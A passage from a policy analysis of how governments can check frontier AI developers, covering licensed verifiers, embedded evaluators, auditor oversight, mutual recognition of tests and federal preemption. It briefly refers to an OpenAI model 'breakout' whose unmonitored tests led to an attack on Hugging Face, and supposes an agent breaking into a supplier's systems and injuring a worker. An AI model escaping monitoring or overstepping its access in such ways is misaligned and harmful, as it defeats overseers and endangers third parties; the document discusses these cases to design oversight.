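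California will therefore recognise checkers without specifying what result a model must achieve. A developer might hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers, or to have something to show a court after an accident. These are fairly weak reasons to invite criticism, and the developers that most need an outside check will probably be the least interested. California's November 2026 report, on which Hadfield advised, recommended making independent oversight mandatory. The governor also reports ordering agencies to fast-track SB 813 and AB 1405.

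A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, is closer to the theory because it would be compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their standards of practice and receive their results. Each large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, and the Illinois auditor doesn't have to make that second assessment. The Center could discipline an IVO and refer a developer to the US Attorney General.

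The draft might not settle what "adequate" means, so two IVOs could still disagree. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft in Congress.

Virginia's SB 384 only directs officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper, and TechNet describes Connecticut's law as a pilot programme. But WilmerHale counts both states as having independent verification laws, which makes California the third. Ohio also has a proposal.

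### Evaluators inside the company

Outside auditors arrive months after most decisions are made. California's AB 1, introduced in December 2026, would instead have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines "large" as spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz lists a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center among the bill's other provisions.

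OpenAI's breakout shows what an embedded evaluator might add. Someone who could read every team's reports might have connected the warning signs in May with the security problem in July before the attack on Hugging Face. But an evaluator can only read what someone records, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover the tests that led to the break-in. The right to ask for better monitoring may therefore be as valuable as working inside the company.

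The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has had resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s and now stations them at every operating power plant. They work for the NRC, which recovers most of its budget through compulsory fees on the companies it regulates. Inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that one is coming. The NRC also limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

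Inspectors based at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

Large US banks also have government examiners on their premises. Dozens were at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had withheld information from its main regulator, and that the regulator had overlooked warnings in the reports it did receive, including repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

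These cases suggest a few rules for AB 1. The state should employ the evaluators, or at least pay them from fees it collects, and move them to another developer every year or two. A central office, perhaps the proposed centre, should compare their findings, because an evaluator who sees only one company may come to think its habits are normal. The law should also specify that an evaluator's silence isn't approval. Otherwise, a developer facing a lawsuit could argue that the state's own evaluator attended the meeting and raised no objection.

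Embedded evaluators have better access than any other checkers, but access alone doesn't let them stop a release. If an evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, someone else has to decide. AB 1 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, so the evaluator would at least have an agency to contact.

### Who checks the checkers

Private auditors need supervision too, as US investors learned from the energy company Enron. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Arthur Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts.

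Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints its members and approves its standards. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. Congress also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

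The audited company still pays, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor. The results are mixed even after two decades. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023. That rate exaggerates the problem, since inspectors pick many of the riskier audits. But it still shows how much poor work can go unnoticed in a field with detailed standards, licensed professionals and a century of practice.

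The audit firm KPMG recruited staff from its inspector, the PCAOB, and used leaked lists of the audits due for inspection to improve its files in advance. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI audit firm that knew which of its audits the state would repeat could improve its files for those audits in the same way.

Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit, so that it could hire specialists and revise its methods faster than a government department. The government would have the final say on its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for specialities, since a firm good at cybersecurity might know nothing about biological weapons. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and staff would have to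 wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published reviews of audit quality.

This is a much stronger system than California's register, because inspectors would look for bad audits instead of waiting for a complaint. Without agreed standards, the new body could begin by checking whether auditors examined what they claimed to, kept records and disclosed their conflicts of interest. Having two firms audit the same developer would then help the body write standards.

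The body would also need to be independent of the small profession of AI evaluators. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The signatures show wide support among the people who would do the work, but those people would also benefit from rules that create demand for it.

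### Objections to private and public checkers

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" and asked for independent auditors with certification, clear standards and legal accountability. That description is fair, but it is a better reason to build an auditing profession than to leave developers unchecked, because few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise concluded from the letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. A government could start by requiring limited audits that firms can already do, and require deeper ones later.

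An earlier draft of SB 813 would have required a seven-member commission to set standards for every use of AI. The Chamber also argued that no seven people could have the expertise to do this. Legislators dropped the commission and told the agency to convene working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This change addresses the complaint about expertise but gives developers more influence over the criteria for their own checkers.

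TechNet objects that developers will face a different system in each state. SB 813 requires its agency to align with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. That should prevent some duplication, but it won't help if two states have conflicting requirements. A federal licence would solve the problem better, provided Congress doesn't override state checks before federal ones are running.

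Sceptics of private verification expect a developer to get whatever opinion it pays for, and the Gujarat and Enron cases both support them. Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks answer this objection much better than the usual appeal to auditors' reputations, because under Gujarat's old rules the reputation that mattered was one for leniency. SB 813 contains none of these three safeguards, so the objection still applies to it. The alternative is to rely entirely on government testers, but Brundage and colleagues point out that governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and speed. The AI Office's 36 evaluators are evidence of this, although a legislature could decide to pay for more.

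People who fear state overreach object most to embedded evaluators. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and an official working inside an AI company could pressure it over the answers. An evaluator's notes might also reach the police, a competitor or a foreign spy. A good law would limit evaluators to catastrophic risks, keep a record of every request they make and restrict how other agencies can use what they learn. These limits would reduce the danger, but a government determined to abuse its access might ignore them.

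In the United States, a developer could also bring a constitutional challenge against a rule that gave evaluators unlimited access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest police demands for their guest records before a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries. Nuclear operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licence, but nobody needs a licence to train a model. AB 1 would be easier to defend if a developer could take a disputed request to a judge within a few days, with the records left unaltered in the meantime.

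### Combining the designs

| | Public regulator | Auditor hired by the developer | Licensed IVO | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EU AI Office (in force) | Illinois (enacted, audits from 2028) | California SB 813 (enacted, voluntary); federal draft | California AB 1 (proposed) |
| Who appoints | Government | Developer | Developer, from a recognised list | State |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Developer | Usually the developer | Ideally the state, from compulsory fees |
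| Access | Broad legal powers, limited staff time | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | By agreement in California; unredacted records and staff in the federal draft | Continuous |
| Who answers for a mistake | The agency, to courts and politicians | The auditor, mainly to its client | The IVO, which can lose its status | The state |
| How it tends to fail | Too few experts, political pressure | Leniency to keep the client | Competition to be lenient | Growing too close to the company |

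Public regulators and private auditors work well together, because the auditors supply staff that the regulator lacks, and the regulator can repeat some audits to make up for the auditors' lack of independence. Suppose private firms carry out 20 audits a year, and the regulator repeats each with a probability of one in five. It would repeat about four a year, which a unit of 36 people could manage alongside its own investigations. If a firm did four dishonest audits a year, the chance that the regulator would repeat at least one of them would be 59 percent in the first year and 83 percent over two years. The regulator would also have to assign the auditors, or at least ban firms whose work failed the check.

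An embedded evaluator knows the company well but may have stopped questioning its habits, while a visiting auditor asks obvious questions but can miss anything that happened between visits. The evaluator could tell the auditor where to look, and the auditor's report would show whether the evaluator had missed something. This works only if they don't depend on the same records. If both rely on the developer's records, for example, both will probably overlook a test environment that the developer leaves unmonitored.

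A register and voluntary IVOs add little to each other, because both let the developer choose its checker and neither involves routine repeat checks. This is the biggest weakness in both of California's new laws. The state could fix much of it without waiting for agreed risk thresholds. AB 1405 already lets the agency adopt further professional standards for auditors, so the agency could restore the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a client. Random assignment and a common pool would probably need a new law, and could be added to AB 1.

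## Coordinating checks by several governments

A frontier developer sells the same model almost everywhere, so several governments will check the model at once. Each has its own forms, deadlines and definitions, and none has to accept another's findings.

### One release, four authorities

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's Code of Practice and in March 2028 releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the current start dates hold, every duty in the four laws will apply by then. The developer would have to give documents to the EU, California, New York and Illinois.

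The EU learns of a new model first, because only the EU requires developers to give notice before release. US states might learn of the model from a developer's quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but otherwise they find out when the developer publishes its transparency report.

| Document | Can the developer reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | One version can serve all three states; Brussels needs more risks and measurable risk tiers |
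| Transparency report | One version can serve all three states |
| Full report on the model's risks | Only Brussels requires it, but the states' summaries can come from it |
| Incident report | The states ask for nearly the same facts; Brussels also expects a plan to fix the problem |
| Independent audit | Only Illinois requires it; it could show Brussels that the developer followed its framework, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable |

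According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording of the requirements differs slightly, and New York asks for more detail, so a developer should write for New York. The Illinois General Assembly accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as the "system card" many developers already publish, but the risk summaries must be machine-readable.

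Incidents are harder to coordinate. Suppose one of the model's agents breaks into a supplier's computers and copies files without hurting anyone. Under the Code, the developer would probably have to report this to the EU within five days. It would probably not have to report it to any of the three states, because their nearly identical definitions of a critical safety incident don't seem to cover it.

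If the agent also interfered with a warehouse machine and injured a worker, the states would require reports too, but on different dates. Suppose engineers have good reason to believe on 3 May that their model was responsible, and confirm it on 10 May. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief", so that report is due on 6 May. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a similar trigger for New York's deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its report could be due on 18 May or 25 May, depending on which date counts as the discovery.

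The authorities can't easily fill these gaps by sharing reports. California may share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois has a similar list. Neither list mentions foreign authorities, so Illinois could hold a report that EU regulators need and have no clear power to share it. The developer could solve this by sending every report to all four authorities, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily.

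The European Commission could also act first, because it can act without a court, but after the Hugging Face attack California sued while the Commission was still asking questions. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

The EU also relies on authorities in its member states. They had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 states had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, as 高 notes. The delay matters less for frontier models themselves than for the hiring or credit-scoring products that companies build on them, because national authorities will do much of the checking of those products. The AI Office supervises frontier models directly, and the Commission has opened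 its own complaints tool for matters the Office handles.

### Copying each other's law

The three US states have coordinated by passing almost the same text, which was quick because it needed no treaty or joint agency. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI backs this approach as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become a national standard without Congress. Law firms disagree about how well the laws match. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized", while Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls New York's law "another unique state standard".

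Copying a law also copies its mistakes, such as the narrow definition of an incident that California officials believe excluded the Hugging Face attack. The laws can also diverge. If California passes AB 1 with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its law will cover models that the other two don't. Each state's courts may also interpret the shared wording differently.

### Recognising another government's checks

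Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own law but accepts tests or audits that another government has approved. The developer then needs one cyber test instead of four. Governments have to agree on three things first.

One thing governments need to agree on is the method, including the tasks, token budget, scoring and treatment of cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started on this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in early 2026 the network's members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, check their results for errors and report uncertainty. The members hadn't agreed on how flexible a report template should be, so even a common form for certificates is some way off.

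Governments also have to trust each other's testers, which can take decades. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but recognition began only in 2017. The US regulator assessed the member states' inspectorates one by one and finished in 2019. AI testers lack the decades of experience and detailed rules that those inspectors had.

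The third requirement is protecting secrets. A foreign authority can't judge a test it knows nothing about, but publishing the details of a weapons test could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Canada's institute proposes maximum transparency with exceptions for such material, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The exceptions cover many of the tests that matter most under the frontier laws, so governments would need a confidential way to share those tests.

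The state laws already recognize federal standards in a limited, one-way form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that each law lets developers comply through a designated federal standard if it is substantially equivalent. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, this begins with federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate audits at least as rigorous as its own. The same approach could work for rules from another state or the EU.

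### What happened when governments tested together

The International Network has run three joint exercises that show how much competent teams' results can differ. In the first, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on two public benchmarks.

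| Team | School mathematics, first result (%) | School mathematics, after joint debugging (%) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gaps had different causes. In mathematics, the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted answers from its text differently. After they found these differences by sharing code and logs, the gap shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6. In reading comprehension, the US team had spent longer improving its instructions to the model and had it reason step by step. That was a legitimate choice, so debugging would not remove the gap. The teams would have to agree in advance how much effort to put into improving the model's performance.

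These conditions made agreement easier. Anyone could download the model, the benchmarks were public, and software could score the answers. Technical staff also met every week.

The second exercise, in early 2025, looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

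The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents in two parts, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. In one part, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Native speakers and two other AI models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The AI judges disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

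Human annotators also disagreed about whether a run showed harm, and they had to debate whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The answer depends partly on a country's privacy norms, so better software won't settle that question.

In the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly available models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The teams started from a common setup and varied different settings, so the results are better evidence of what changes a score than of how closely the teams agreed. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Making the answers more random worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

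Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one task, a typing error in the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues say that more capable models could probably have worked around many of the faults, but that the published success rates may be too low. If a government accepted such a result as proof that a model can't hack, it would be relying partly on failures caused by the test.

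### Accepting a foreign certificate

Suppose all three countries in the first exercise had required extra safeguards for any model scoring 80 or more in reading comprehension. The same model would have needed them based on the US result but not the British or Singaporean one. Under mutual recognition, the developer could have used the British certificate to avoid the US requirement. Developers would learn which country's testers got the lowest scores, just as they can learn which private auditor is the most lenient.

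Governments can reduce this problem by accepting each other's test results when they are far from the threshold and repeating the tests when they are close. If competent teams typically differ by up to 10 points and the threshold is 50 percent, an authority could accept a foreign score of 35 but repeat a test that produced 45. It should more readily accept a foreign finding that a model is dangerous, provided the transcripts show that the model really succeeded at the task.

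Governments can reuse each other's factual findings more easily than each other's scores. If an Illinois auditor confirms that outside specialists tested a model for 20 days, EU regulators have little reason to check again. They can use that fact and still decide for themselves whether 20 days was enough. Governments could therefore start by recognizing each other's checks of records and logs, well before they agree on a risk threshold.

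Governments could go further by creating a shared testing body. They would send it their best specialists, the developer would disclose its confidential information once, and each government would apply its own threshold to the same result. The International Network is the closest existing institution, but it writes guidance and runs exercises rather than certifying models. It plans to write guidance on testing agents next. With a single body, one faulty test could mislead every member, so some governments should keep repeating a sample of its work.

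Political control would be hard to settle. NIST (2026) says that its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a national agency, but a body that certifies American products for Europe would need testers who don't answer to either side.

### Should federal law replace state rules?

In the United States, Congress can preempt state rules, meaning replace them with federal ones. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. About a week later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

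The Great American AI Act, the federal draft on licensed auditors, would make audits compulsory in exchange for a temporary freeze on state laws. Unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The best argument for a single federal rule is that a frontier model is a national product. A developer won't build one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state effectively makes the rule for people who can't vote there. The federal government also has its own model testers and classified information about threats, and only it can make a treaty on recognising foreign tests. Illinois accepts a version of this argument, since its law stops its cities from regulating AI.

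The states' best argument is that no federal rule exists to replace theirs. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. Removing the state laws before a federal law passes would leave developers with no binding frontier rules in the country where most of them are based. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC has a strong case against an executive order alone, because a president can't make law without Congress. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with powers Congress has given it.

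As of December 2026, the state laws are still in force and nobody has formally introduced the federal draft. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are possible. The states' equivalence clauses suggest a compromise that meets both arguments. Congress could set a standard strict enough for the states to accept in place of their own, and each state would keep its rules until the replacement worked.

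### Britain's and China's plans

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the UK will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Unlike the International Network, the G20 includes China, so the Compact could reach developers that no existing joint exercise covers.

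A political promise of "independent checks" would not settle who tests, by what method or what result is acceptable. Incident reporting looks easier to start with, because governments could agree on a short common form without agreeing on how much risk to tolerate. Britain has experienced testers to offer, but it wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. That is slightly awkward, because Britain is asking others to accept checks that its own law doesn't yet require. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico story, points to American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable.

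China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If China publishes its test methods, foreign teams could run them on publicly downloadable Chinese models and compare results. If the standards mainly concern which content a model may produce, they will do little to help judge the risk of a cyberattack.

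### When the home government won't cooperate

A foreign authority has some power over any developer that wants to sell in its market. But a developer may not need that market, or its own government may forbid it to answer the authority's requests. China's data security law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

What outsiders can still find out depends largely on whether they can download the model.

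| Question | Downloadable model | Model on the developer's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help with a cyberattack? | Yes, outsiders can test it with its safeguards removed | Only partly, through the public version |
| How much computation did training take? | A rough estimate from its size and any published data | A rougher estimate |
| Is there a more capable unreleased model? | No way to tell | No way to tell |
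| Could a thief copy the weights? | They are already public | No way to check the protections |
| Has the developer lost control of a model? | Only if a victim or employee reports it | Only if a victim or employee reports it |

Records of chip sales can help a little in answering the third question. 100,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. A government that knows another country has those chips therefore knows that the country could train such a model. It can't tell from the sales records whether the chips were used to train one large model, train a hundred small ones or answer customers' questions.
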